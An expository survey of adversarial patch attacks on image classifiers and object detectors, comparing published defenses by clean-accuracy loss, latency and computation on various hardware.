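# What Adversarial Patch Defenses Cost in Clean Accuracy and Computation

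## What does a patch defense cost, and how is the cost measured?

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make a computer-vision model fail. Because the region is confined, the attacker can print it. A sticker on a road sign or a sheet of cardboard held against the chest may be enough, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the camera or the computer behind it. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses since 2017. Nearly all of them cause the model to make more mistakes on ordinary images, take longer to process each image, or both. Whether a defense is practical for a vehicle or a surveillance camera depends on the size of these two effects, and published figures for them are harder to compare than they appear.

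### The attack and the defenses

The simplest target is an image classifier, a model that assigns one label to a whole picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labeled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a small printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker, they pasted a patch into many training images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the probability of the label they wanted. Formally, the patch p maximizes the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)), where ŷ is that label and A pastes p into image x at location l after a transformation t such as a rotation. Averaging over many images lets the patch work in scenes the attacker has never seen. An ordinary picture of a toaster, tested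 the same way, changed the label to "toaster" far less often than the patch did.

An object detector has a harder task than a classifier because it must draw a box around each object in a scene and give every box a label and a confidence score. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked the detector YOLOv2 with a patch of about 40 by 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body. They optimized the patch to lower the detector's "objectness" score, its estimate that a box contains an object, and added two terms to the loss function to keep the colors printable and the pattern smooth. On pedestrian photographs with the patch pasted in, the detector found 26.46% of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise it found 87.14%, so covering part of the body accounts for little of the loss in detections.

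A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls these "disappearance" and "creation" attacks, and warns that inconspicuous stickers that produce phantom stop signs could put a road-sign detector out of service. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) demonstrates both attacks in drives on real roads. The patterns used in recent appearing attacks can be hard for people to recognize as signs. In the user study of *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), only 21% of participants took the generated pattern for a normal sign.

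Defenses come in four kinds:

- Find-and-erase defenses look for the part of the image that resembles a patch and black it out, blur it or fill it in before the model runs.
- Regenerating defenses use a generative model to redraw the image, or the suspicious part of it, as an ordinary photograph would look.
- Retraining, usually under the name adversarial training, gives the model patched images with correct labels so that it learns to disregard patches.
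- Certified defenses arrange the computation so that a patch can corrupt only a limited share of the evidence, and then prove that the rest settles the answer.

Erasing, regenerating and retraining are empirical defenses, so their robustness is measured against particular attacks, not proven. A certified defense has a proof that no patch within a stated size and number can change certain predictions. For a classifier M and an image x with correct label y, let A(x) be the set of all images an attacker could make from x by filling one allowed region. The proof establishes that M(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this proof succeeds. As Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *PATCHCURE*, a certified robust accuracy of 61.6% means that no attacker with a patch of the stated shape and size, however well informed, can push accuracy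 on those test images below 61.6%. To provide this guarantee, many certified defenses use 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

Clean accuracy is the defended model's accuracy on images without a patch. Almost every image a camera takes has no patch, so a defense that lowers clean accuracy causes more errors even when there is no attack.

For detectors, the corresponding score is clean average precision. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve traced by varying this threshold, and mAP is the mean AP over object classes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, and the required overlap strongly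 affects the score. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured an mAP of 0.562 for the undefended detector YOLO-small on the COCO dataset at a required overlap of 0.5, but 0.371 when averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, so a drop of two points is a larger relative loss on the stricter scale.

A defense can lose clean accuracy through false alarms, in which it mistakes harmless content for a patch and erases it. Local gradients smoothing (LGS), a find-and-erase method, smooths regions where neighboring pixels differ sharply, because patches tend to look like that, but many ordinary objects do too. In tests by Wu and colleagues, LGS lowered the mAP from 0.562 to 0.472. False alarms can also affect the objects a detector is meant to find. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that PAD, which locates patches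 with the help of a large segmentation model, was prone to mistake people for patches in photographs of real scenes.

Clean accuracy can also fall without any erasing, because the defense weakens the model. When Wu and colleagues retrained the same detector on patched stop signs, its mAP on ordinary COCO images fell to 0.539.

### Test images and the standard patch

Researchers usually test classifier defenses on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Two common reference points are the undefended models ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer. On this dataset, Xiang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 80.1% for ResNet-50 and 83.7% for ViT-B.

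For detectors, Zheng and colleagues identify COCO and INRIA-Person as the main datasets. COCO contains everyday scenes with many kinds of objects, while INRIA-Person contains pedestrians, mostly at full length. Thys and colleagues chose INRIA-Person as the better match for a surveillance camera because COCO's annotators marked even a lone hand as a person. Thys and colleagues also took the detector's own output on the unpatched images as the correct answer, so the undefended detector gets a perfect score on those images by construction. A clean score computed this way measures agreement with the undefended detector, including its mistakes.

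The usual patch in classifier tests is one square that covers 2% of the pixels, or 32 by 32 in an image of 224 by 224. The attacker can put anything inside the square and place it anywhere in the image, so a certificate has to cover all 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. The 2% is a convention for comparing methods and does not come from measurements of real attacks. A printed patch fills more of the frame as the camera approaches, and certified robust accuracy falls as the patch grows. The convention also does not carry over to person detection, where Thys and colleagues positioned the patch relative to each person's bounding box.

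### Four measures of computation

Latency is the time to process one image, and throughput is the number of images processed per second. Researchers also count arithmetic operations and record peak memory. These four measures rank models differently, as measurements by Xiang and colleagues on a single workstation graphics processor (GPU) show. Smoothed ViT in the table is a certified defense that classifies many small crops of the image and takes a vote.

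| Model | Operations per image (billions) | Throughput (images/s) | Latency (ms) | GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 4.1 | 295.5 | 11.8 | 254.8 |
| ViT-B, undefended | 17.6 | 191.7 | 7.5 | 360.6 |
| Smoothed ViT, most robust version | 920.8 | 0.8 | 1,577.1 | 344.5 |

ResNet-50 does less than a quarter of ViT-B's arithmetic and processes 50% more images per second, yet it takes longer on a single image. This is probably because its 50 layers must run one after another, and one small image does not keep a GPU busy. Memory use is an even more misleading indicator of running time than operation count. Smoothed ViT takes 210 times as long as the undefended ViT-B but uses slightly less memory, because a program can process its crops in small groups instead of holding them all in memory at once. Smoothed ViT performs 52 times as many operations as ViT-B, so its operation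 count understates the slowdown by a factor of four.

Part of the disagreement comes from batch size, the number of images a GPU processes together. The throughput column uses batches of four, while the latency column uses single images. ViT-B processes only 113.4 images per second when given one at a time. A vehicle with several cameras can fill a batch at once, but with a single camera at 30 frames per second, the first frame would have to wait 100 ms for the fourth.

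The figures also depend on the hardware. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for its find-and-erase defense on three machines. Placed before a ResNet-50 classifier, the defense took 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop, 0.20 on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots, and 0.32 on the cheaper Orin Nano. The defense runs on the general-purpose processor (CPU) while the classifier runs on the GPU, and the developers process two to four images together on the CPU to keep the GPU busy. This maintains throughput but does not reduce latency, since each image on the Orin still spends 0.20 seconds in the defense and another 0.06 in the classifier. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.7 meters in that time.

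Inefficient code can also make a defense slow, especially in steps that run on the CPU. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, rewrote one statistical step of PAD and cut its time on the first frame from 8.278 to 0.076 seconds, with identical outputs. They estimate that the original code would have needed 10.62 seconds per decision in their robot-control tests, compared with 2.42 after the change. Reported times for LGS also differ. Wu and colleagues put its running time at 1.1 times that of the detector alone, while Zheng and colleagues recorded 832 ms per image. The method is nominally the same, so the code and the machine must account for most of the difference.

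The measured cost also depends on whether a paper reports the average or the worst case. Zhu and colleagues' own defense, which protects a robot arm, reexamines the scene thoroughly once every 20 control steps. Its mean time is 549 ms per step, but ordinary steps take 263 ms and thorough ones take 5,854 ms, so a controller with a one-second deadline would miss it at every thorough check. The on-demand version of AdROD is also slower at some times than others, because it runs its extra detectors only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly. Its speed drops from 68.7 frames per second in normal driving to an average of 13.9 under attack, when a late answer does the most harm.

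### The frame budget

The frame budget is the time available to process each image before the next one arrives. It is 100 ms at 10 frames per second, 50 ms at 20, and about 33 ms at 30.

The detector itself uses part of this time. Wu and colleagues measured YOLO-small at 66.9 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older embedded computer, or about 15 ms per image. That leaves a defense roughly 18 ms per image at 30 frames per second, 35 ms at 20 and 85 ms at 10. One can also count in forward passes, which are complete runs of a neural network on one input. The Xavier can run the detector twice in total per image at 30 frames per second, and six times at 10. A defense that calls the detector dozens of times per image is too slow for that computer at these frame rates, however accurate it is.

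Meeting the frame budget depends on throughput. A system that processes several frames at once can keep up with the camera and still deliver each result late, so a vehicle also needs a latency limit. Wu and colleagues use a perception deadline of 100 ms.

### What the cost buys

An undefended model loses no clean accuracy and adds no computation, but its certified robust accuracy is zero. A defense can always reduce these losses by protecting less, so they need to be reported alongside robustness. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between clean performance, certified robustness and computation in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. Of the two certified defenses they use as examples, PatchCleanser is accurate and robust but slow, while PatchGuard is fast but loses much more clean accuracy and is only moderately robust.

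The measured robustness of an empirical defense depends on how much the attacker knows about it. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense. Against LGS, for example, the attacker penalizes sharp pixel changes while optimizing the patch, which leaves the defense little to detect. Zheng and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on a range of empirical defenses and concluded that they "can substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC, which finds patches with a segmentation network, was the fastest method in their comparison at 44 ms per image, but adaptive patches bypassed it easily. PAD was much more robust but took about 32 seconds per image. Zheng and colleagues attribute its robustness to the difficulty of optimizing a patch through its large segmentation model, so a better optimization method could make PAD less robust.

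Retraining has the same problem. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) optimizes patches against the detector YOLOv10, retrains the detector on them, then repeats the process with new patches optimized against the retrained detector. The retrained detectors did better than their predecessors, but under the newest patches they regained only part of their original performance.

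Robust accuracy measured in attack tests is an upper limit on a defense's accuracy against the best possible attacker, and a stronger attack may lower it. Certified robust accuracy is a lower limit that holds for every patch within the stated size and number. If one defense scores 60% in attack tests and another is certified at 45%, we cannot tell from these numbers which protects better.

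## What does it cost to find the patch and erase it?

A find-and-erase defense scores each region of the image for how much it resembles a patch, masks the regions that score above a threshold, cleans up the mask and fills in the masked pixels. The detector then runs on the edited image. Since the detector needs no changes, an operator can add such a defense to a system already in use. Clean accuracy falls mainly because the defense erases harmless regions that it mistakes for patches. Most of the added time comes from scoring, although an elaborate fill can take longer.

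### One defense, step by step

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, measured the effect of most of these steps separately for their defense, NutNet. NutNet cuts a 416-by-416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and reconstructs each one with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A block's score is its reconstruction error, the average difference between the block and its reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary photographs would learn to copy any input, including patches, so the developers also pasted noise into some training images and trained the network to turn those images into pure noise. As a result, it reconstructs ordinary blocks well and patches badly.

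NutNet has one threshold for the average error of a block and another for the error of a single pixel. In tests with YOLOv2 on INRIA-Person, the lowest pair of thresholds suppressed an appearing attack completely, but clean AP fell from 0.847 to 0.800. With the highest pair, clean AP was 0.877. AP under a hiding attack rose from 0.648 to 0.794, probably because NutNet masked less of each person. However, the appearing attack worked again, and the detector's AP for the nonexistent person, which should be zero, rose to 0.457.

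To clean up the mask, NutNet covers a pixel only if both its own error and its block's error exceed their thresholds. YOLOv3's clean mAP on COCO dropped by 8.1 points (hundredths of mAP) with the block threshold alone and by 19.9 points with the pixel threshold alone, but by less than 2 points with both. Many other defenses clean their masks with erosion, which shrinks every masked area until small specks vanish, and dilation, which enlarges what remains.

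NutNet fills the masked pixels with gray. Lin and colleagues also tried filling them with an inpainting network, which generates plausible content. This raised AP on patched images by about four points but reduced the frame rate to 43% of its previous value. On clean images, which needed almost no repair, the rate still dropped from 31.3 to 16.0 frames per second.

Even a perfect mask cannot restore what the patch covers. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues gave their defense the exact position of every patch and filled each one with the dataset's average color. On the detection dataset PASCAL VOC, average precision (AP) was 43.0%, compared with 49.2% on clean images.

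Lin and colleagues report that NutNet lowers clean accuracy by 0.4% overall and adds 8% to running time. The accuracy loss varies with the detector and the images. On COCO, mAP fell by 0.3 points for YOLOv2, 1.4 for YOLOv4 and 1.9 for YOLOv3. Blocks of 26 by 26 pixels would have reduced YOLOv3's loss to 0.2 points and been almost as effective against an attack that hides people from the detector.

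Lin and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, optimizing patches both to fool the detector and to have a low reconstruction error. These two goals conflicted. When they gave reconstruction error a large weight, undefended YOLOv3 had an AP of 0.630 against the patch, compared with 0.206 against an ordinary patch. With NutNet, AP stayed above 0.76 for all three YOLO detectors they attacked this way.

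### Which images cause false alarms

The clean loss of a find-and-erase defense can be close to zero on one dataset and severe on another. Lin and colleagues ran several defenses in front of YOLOv3 on unpatched images from two datasets:

| Defense | Clean AP, INRIA-Person | Clean mAP, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.513 |
| LGS | 0.962 | 0.462 |
| Jedi | 0.964 | 0.439 |
| SAC | 0.961 | 0.518 |
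| NutNet | 0.951 | 0.494 |

LGS and Jedi, which both look for busy texture, don't reduce clean accuracy on photographs of pedestrians, but they reduce it by 5 to 7 points on COCO. A pedestrian in INRIA-Person is usually large, and a detector can recognize the person even if the defense blurs a patterned shirt. Small objects are more vulnerable. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that a rule tuned to coarse patterns can mistake the outline of a small object for part of a patch and mask the whole object.

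Natural textures cause false alarms too. *APRICOT* (2019), which introduced a dataset of photographed physical patches, tested whether reconstruction error could locate them. The error was higher for patches than for most backgrounds, but it was also high for foliage and similar fine textures. A camera facing a hedge could therefore have more false alarms than either dataset suggests.

SAC's network learned from examples of patches and masks little that does not resemble them. This helps preserve clean accuracy, but it also makes SAC miss unfamiliar patches. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that SAC located all patches made of localized noise, the kind it had trained on. For five of six natural-looking designs, which imitate ordinary pictures, it located at most 1.33% of the patches.

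### Scoring rules from 2019 to 2024

LGS, from 2019, measures texture by its gradient, the change in brightness from one pixel to the next. It divides the image into overlapping blocks and dims the pixels in those with a high average gradient, in proportion to each pixel's gradient. This takes only simple arithmetic, and Lin and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 9%.

Jedi (2023) finds patches using entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a window are. If pₖ is the share of pixels with value k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. It is zero for a plain wall and highest when every value is equally common. Jedi computes entropy for windows of several sizes, uses an autoencoder to join scattered detections into plausible patch shapes, and fills those areas in from the surrounding pixels. Lin and colleagues measured its speed at about one frame per second, though some of the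 slowness may come from the official implementation, which is in Matlab. Jedi also requires estimates of the usual entropy of clean images and of patches, and Jing and colleagues had to retune it for some attacks.

Z-mask, which Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues published in 2023, computes its score from the protected network's activations, the internal values the network produces as it processes an image. A patch usually has to cause unusually strong activations to override the rest of the image, so Z-mask marks the places where activations are far above their normal range. The network computes the activations anyway, so the score adds little computation, but the network has to run again on the masked image. A related method, APE, avoids this second run by limiting the excessive values inside the network. When Zhang and colleagues added APE to an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, clean AP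 on INRIA-Person was 95.99%, compared with 95.96% without it.

Other defenses train a separate network to recognize patches. Adversarial pixel masking and SAC, from *Segment and Complete* (2021), both use a U-Net, a compact network that labels each pixel as patch or background. SAC then completes the patch's outline, assuming that patches have regular shapes. Its network has just over a million parameters, but Lin and colleagues found that it typically halved the detector's speed.

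PatchZero uses a larger segmentation network and fills the patch with the dataset's average color. Xu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 81.48% on ImageNet, compared with 81.62% for the undefended classifier. On PASCAL VOC, clean AP fell from 49.2% to 48.4%. Classifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 12 minutes instead of 8 on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, or about 14 ms per image instead of 10. GPU memory rose from 1.96 to 3.33 GB.

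Part of PatchZero's extra computation occurs in training, because the second training stage generates new adaptive patches at every step. Even with this training, an adaptive attack with a patch covering 2% of the image reduced accuracy to 55.46%. When the defense was given the exact position of each patch, the same fill kept accuracy above 81%, so nearly all the remaining loss came from failures to locate the patch.

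Wu, Wang and colleagues' *NAPGuard* replaces the segmentation network with a second object detector whose only class is "patch". They designed it for natural-looking patches, whose fine detail blends in with the surroundings. It also trains on versions of each image with the fine detail strengthened, so that it learns to find patches in equally busy surroundings. At run time, NAPGuard uses a Fourier transform to find areas rich in coarse, natural-looking content and blurs them before the patch detector runs. Each frame therefore needs this filtering and the patch detector in addition to the original detector. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on INRIA-Person, NAPGuard lowered the clean AP of an adversarially trained YOLOv8 by 1.2 points but did not lower that of an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN.

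PAD needs no examples of patches. Jing and colleagues reasoned that a patch has nothing to do with its surroundings, so they compared each window of the image with its four neighbors. For two windows A and B, PAD computes the mutual information

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is how often the pixel values a and b occur at matching positions. The result is zero if the values in one window are no help in predicting those in the other. By this reasoning a patch should score low, yet the published formulas treat high values as suspicious. The likely explanation is that the windows are small and there are 256 possible pixel values. In a busy window, almost every pair of values occurs only once, and the estimate comes out high whether or not the windows are related. PAD's score may therefore behave much like Jedi's entropy.

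PAD adds a second score by saving the image again as a JPEG and measuring how much each area changes. A patch with a different compression history from the rest of the image should change by a different amount. This works better for patches pasted into a file than for printed ones, which the camera photographs together with the rest of the scene. PAD then averages the two scores and keeps the highest fifth of values in every image, even if there is no patch. On clean images these values are usually scattered, and erosion removes most of them.

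To find exact borders, PAD runs the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general-purpose network that outlines every object in the picture. PAD then blacks out each segment if at least half of it lies in a suspicious area. Clean AP on INRIA-Person fell by 0.02 points for Faster R-CNN and 0.34 for YOLOv3, and rose by 0.45 for YOLOv5s. Since LGS and Jedi also lose almost nothing on this dataset, these figures are weak evidence about more varied scenes.

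### AntiStyler

Some defenses from 2026 are fast and others are very slow. *AntiStyler* (Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues, CVPR 2026) finds patches using style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. Style transfer describes a style with Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of visual features occur together, regardless of where they are in the image. The developers noticed that patches and random noise both have Gram matrices with unusually large values, so AntiStyler makes the image's style less like that of random noise. Patches change a lot and ordinary areas barely change, so the pixels that change most become the mask.

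AntiStyler's raw mask needs cleaning because it lowers accuracy on clean images. On one set of clean COCO images, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 51.6% without a defense and 48.1% with the raw mask. Dilation alone joined harmless specks into large masked areas, and mAP fell to 32.8%. Adding erosion raised it to 49.1%, and the complete cleanup restored it to 51.6%.

*AntiStyler* reports the following results for COCO, in percent mAP. The Google patch adapts Brown and colleagues' method to detectors, masked PGD optimizes a patch directly against the detector's correct output, and DPatch targets both labels and boxes. The clean scores differ between rows because each attack has its own set of roughly 300 images.

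| Detector and attack | Clean, undefended | Clean, AntiStyler | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, AntiStyler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Google patch | 51.6 | 51.6 | 16.6 | 32.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, masked PGD | 45.8 | 45.8 | 22.3 | 38.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, DPatch | 49.4 | 48.9 | 23.0 | 38.3 |
| DETR, Google patch | 52.8 | 53.0 | 30.8 | 41.7 |
| DETR, masked PGD | 53.6 | 53.6 | 29.0 | 39.6 |
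| DETR, DPatch | 56.8 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 44.4 |

AntiStyler still has false alarms, mostly on vegetation and brightly colored fabrics. In the COCO images where these false alarms changed DETR's output, the masks often lay far from the affected objects and sometimes improved the detections. Results on other datasets were less favorable. On INRIA-Person, the change in clean AP ranged from a gain of 1.7 points for YOLOv3 to a loss of 3.2 for YOLOv4. On Superstore, a dataset of photographed physical patches, every defense tested, including AntiStyler, lowered the clean score.

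AntiStyler needs no training, but its developers tuned its thresholds and filter sizes separately for each dataset. Someone installing it on a new camera would probably have to tune them again, which would require suitable validation images.

With AntiStyler, processing one image took 92.7 ms on Faster R-CNN, up from 43.2 ms for the detector alone, and 85.6 ms on DETR, up from 39.3 ms. These times match the 10 to 12 frames per second given in the paper's abstract. They meet a limit of 100 ms per frame, but not 50 ms. In the same tests, NutNet added only 2 ms to Faster R-CNN but lowered clean mAP by 8 to 9 points, a far larger loss than its developers had measured with other detectors.

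### Spectral decomposition

Zhang and colleagues score texture with a wavelet transform, which separates fine patterns from coarse ones and keeps track of where they are. They use the simplest version, the Haar transform. For each square of four pixels, with a and b above c and d, it computes three differences:

- (b + d − a − c) / 2, right minus left
- (c + d − a − b) / 2, bottom minus top
- (a + d − b − c) / 2, one diagonal minus the other

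The score is the square root of the sum of their squares, averaged over neighboring positions. The transform also computes (a + b + c + d) / 2 for each square, which yields an image half as wide and half as high. Applying the transform to this smaller image picks out patterns twice as coarse. The defense repeats this up to three times, combines the suspicious areas from all levels and blurs them.

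The method runs in front of a Faster R-CNN already trained to resist faint adversarial changes to the whole image, but not patches. On an Nvidia RTX 3080, this detector alone took 22.5 ms per image and had an AP of 55.46% against a patch that hides people. Adding the wavelet mask raised AP by 23.45 points, to 78.91%, and increased the time per image by 3.6%, to 23.3 ms.

The full version of the defense makes four copies of the image, masked with zero, one, two and three levels of the transform. It runs the detector on all four and merges the boxes. This helps with people at different distances, because a mask that suits a large figure can erase a small one. AP rose by another 9.09 points to 88.00%, but processing took 56.8 ms, 2.5 times as long as with the undefended detector. Each additional point took about a hundred times as much processing time as each earlier point. A single mask with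 two levels instead of three raised AP to 81.46% with less computation than the full version.

Clean AP on INRIA-Person did not fall with this detector, but it fell by about 1.6 points with an adversarially trained YOLOv8. On COCO, the strict version of mAP, which averages over overlap thresholds, dropped from 0.374 to 0.349, a relative loss of nearly 7%.

The defense depends heavily on the adversarially retrained detector. Zhang and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks, including one that limited the patch's contrast so that the mask would miss it. When the mask was used with an ordinary Faster R-CNN, that attack reduced AP to 58.78%. With the retrained detector, AP was at least 88.00% under all three attacks.

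Their mathematical argument for this combination has a gap. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet score at level i is at most 2ⁱε. From this they conclude that a patch with a low wavelet score must be a small change to the image, which the retrained detector can handle. That doesn't follow, because a large change can also have a low score. A uniform gray square, for example, scores zero in its interior however much it differs from what it covers. The evidence for the combination therefore comes from the attack tests, and a better attack could still find low-contrast patches that work.

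### APEX

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes a much more elaborate defense, APEX, meant to find patches that are tiny, irregular or similar to the background. Such patches hardly affect statistics computed over a whole image. APEX therefore first runs the detector with a confidence threshold of only 0.1 and examines each resulting box separately, so it does not examine a patch that lies outside every box. This approach assumes that a hiding attack lowers a person's confidence score but rarely pushes it below 0.1. At that threshold, the boxes included 96.8% of the annotated people in INRIA-Person but only 80.9% in COCO.

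Within each box, APEX computes mutual information on a blurred copy, because patches tend to keep their strong contrasts when blurred. It also looks for abrupt changes in the direction and strength of edges. SAM then supplies exact outlines, and the inpainting network LaMa fills the holes.

The complete process took 6.94 to 9.21 seconds per image on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. The search for patches within the boxes used about 63% of that time, inpainting 30% and the initial detector run 7%. Eight GPUs cut the average to 1.21 seconds per image by processing several images in parallel, but a single image would still take about seven seconds. PAD took 4.2 to 6.1 seconds in the same tests, far less than the half minute that Zheng and colleagues recorded.

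The extra work helps most with natural-looking patches. Against one flower-shaped patch, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 76.84% with APEX, 60.23% with PAD and 15.67% with no defense. APEX was only two points better than PAD against the patch of Thys and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues counted a false alarm when a patched image had substantial masking outside the patches. The false alarm rate was 5.63% for noise-like patches, 11.45% for natural-looking ones and 19.46% for infrared images. Without the edge analysis, these rates would have been 23.97%, 32.81% and 35.89%. They don't measure how much clean AP a detector would lose, which depends on whether the masks cover objects.

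### What makes a scoring rule cheap

The table gives the added time as a multiple of one run of the undefended model. The measurements come from different machines and models, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Defense | Added time (undefended model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Spectral decomposition, one detector run | 0.04 |
| NutNet | 0.08 |
| PatchZero | 0.5 |
| SAC | about 1 |
| AntiStyler | 1.1–1.2 |
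| Spectral decomposition, four detector runs | 1.5 |

The rules that need the least computation do a small, fixed amount of arithmetic on each part of the image. The Haar transform consists of additions and subtractions, and NutNet's autoencoder has only about 5,000 parameters. Both classify an area using a few neighboring pixels, which often isn't enough to distinguish a patch from foliage or a small object. PatchZero and SAC can use more of the surrounding scene, but they must run a second large network on every frame.

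PAD and APEX take seconds because they combine window-by-window statistics with SAM. The statistics take less computation than SAM and mark the suspicious areas. SAM, which can't recognize patches, only draws precise borders around those areas, so much of the computation goes into deciding where a patch ends. The statistics are slow partly because of how they are programmed, as Zhu and colleagues showed with a faster version of PAD. Jedi's entropy formula is simple, but its code has to count pixel values in a great many windows.

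Percentages can also understate how much a defense would slow a faster detector, because scoring takes about the same time whichever detector follows. AntiStyler added 46 to 50 ms to both Faster R-CNN and DETR, which roughly doubled their processing time. It would quadruple the processing time of a detector that needs only 15 ms on the same machine.

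## What does it cost to regenerate the image with a generative model?

A find-and-erase defense leaves a hole where the patch was. Regenerating defenses fill it with new image content, usually using a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. Several also use the model to find the patch, because it reproduces ordinary scenery fairly faithfully but patches badly. The main drawback is the time regeneration takes. DisPatch, one of the faster defenses, takes about a third of a second per image on a data-center GPU.

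### Purification step by step

To train a diffusion model, developers mix each photograph x with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The factor aₜ falls from nearly 1 at noise level t = 0 to nearly 0 at the highest level, often t = 1,000. The network estimates the noise from xₜ and t. Solving the equation for x with that noise estimate gives an estimate of the clean image. When the noise is heavy, the estimated image is blurry, so the model moves only a small step toward it, estimates again at the next lower noise level, and repeats until no noise is left.

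DiffPure, a defense from 2022, purifies a camera image by adding noise up to a chosen level and then using a neural network to remove it step by step. The noise obscures the attacker's pattern, and the network fills in what a natural image would probably contain.

Each step needs one forward pass, so latency is roughly the number of steps times the duration of one pass. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2025) gives times for DiffPure on images of 256 by 256 pixels: about 2 seconds when it starts from level 20, 10 seconds from level 100 and 45 seconds from level 500. That is 90 to 100 ms per step, about three times the 33 ms available per frame at 30 frames per second. From level 500, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took 720 seconds, 16 times as long for 16 times as many pixels.

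### Why purification lowers clean accuracy

DiffPure was designed to remove faint changes spread over the whole image, and a patch is much harder to remove. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, tried several amounts of noise and found none that removed the patch and kept the scene. The patch survived at 15% and 50% of the maximum, and the scene lost its structure at 70% and 90%.

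Even moderate noise hides fine detail, and the network has to generate new detail in its place. The result may look natural but lack the feature that distinguishes one class from another. In *DiffPAD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that DiffPure lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 83.9% to 76.4% for the classifier ConvNeXt and from 83.4% to 76.9% for the transformer Swin-V2.

DiffPure raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on patched images from 4.7% to 74.3%, but only against patches optimized without accounting for the defense. These patches were fragile, since JPEG compression reached 74.9% on the same attack. Under an adaptive attack on another classifier, Inception-v3, accuracy with DiffPure was 10.5%.

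In object detection, redrawing the image is particularly risky for small objects. If the redrawn area contains an entire distant pedestrian, nothing in the surroundings indicates that a person was there, and the model may well draw an empty street. To reduce this risk, developers have tried redrawing only the region where the patch seems to be, or redrawing everything but keeping the original pixels wherever the two versions agree.

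### Redrawing only the located region

DIFFender, a defense by Wei and colleagues, uses a diffusion model that accepts text prompts. It adds noise to the image and estimates the clean version in a single step, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. The two estimates differ most where the patch is. DIFFender averages this difference over three repetitions, applies a threshold to get a mask, and smooths and enlarges the mask. It then redraws the masked region with the full sequence of denoising steps. Wei and colleagues tuned the prompts on only eight patched images.

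Finding the patch therefore takes a few passes, while redrawing it takes many. Wei and colleagues describe DIFFender as several times more efficient than DiffPure, and suggest redrawing only when it detects a patch. This lowers the average time but not the worst case. An attacker could force a redraw on every frame by displaying something that looks like a patch, and false alarms would also trigger redraws.

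DiffPAD, from Fu and colleagues, needs no prompts. It shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, then uses a diffusion model to restore the original size. Patches depend on fine detail, so they change more than the rest of the image. DiffPAD estimates the patch's area from the number of strongly changed pixels and slides a square of that area over the image to find the best position. A second round of diffusion redraws the square. The method assumes that a square can enclose the patch, so it is poorly suited to shapes such as adversarial eyeglasses.

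Each round takes 20 forward passes. In the *Supplementary Materials for DiffPAD* (2025), Fu and colleagues report an average of 2.45 seconds for a 256-by-256-pixel image on Nvidia A100 data-center GPUs, or about 60 ms per pass. The table combines their times with accuracies for Inception-v3 under adaptive attacks. Each accuracy comes from 512 ImageNet images that the undefended classifier labeled correctly, so that classifier's clean accuracy is 100% by construction. AdvP is the attack of Brown and colleagues, and LaVAN is a later variant.

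| Defense | Clean accuracy (%) | AdvP (%) | LaVAN (%) | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| SAC | 92.8 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 0.27 |
| Jedi | 92.2 | 67.6 | 20.3 | 0.32 |
| DiffPure | 65.2 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 8.59 |
| DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | no measurement |
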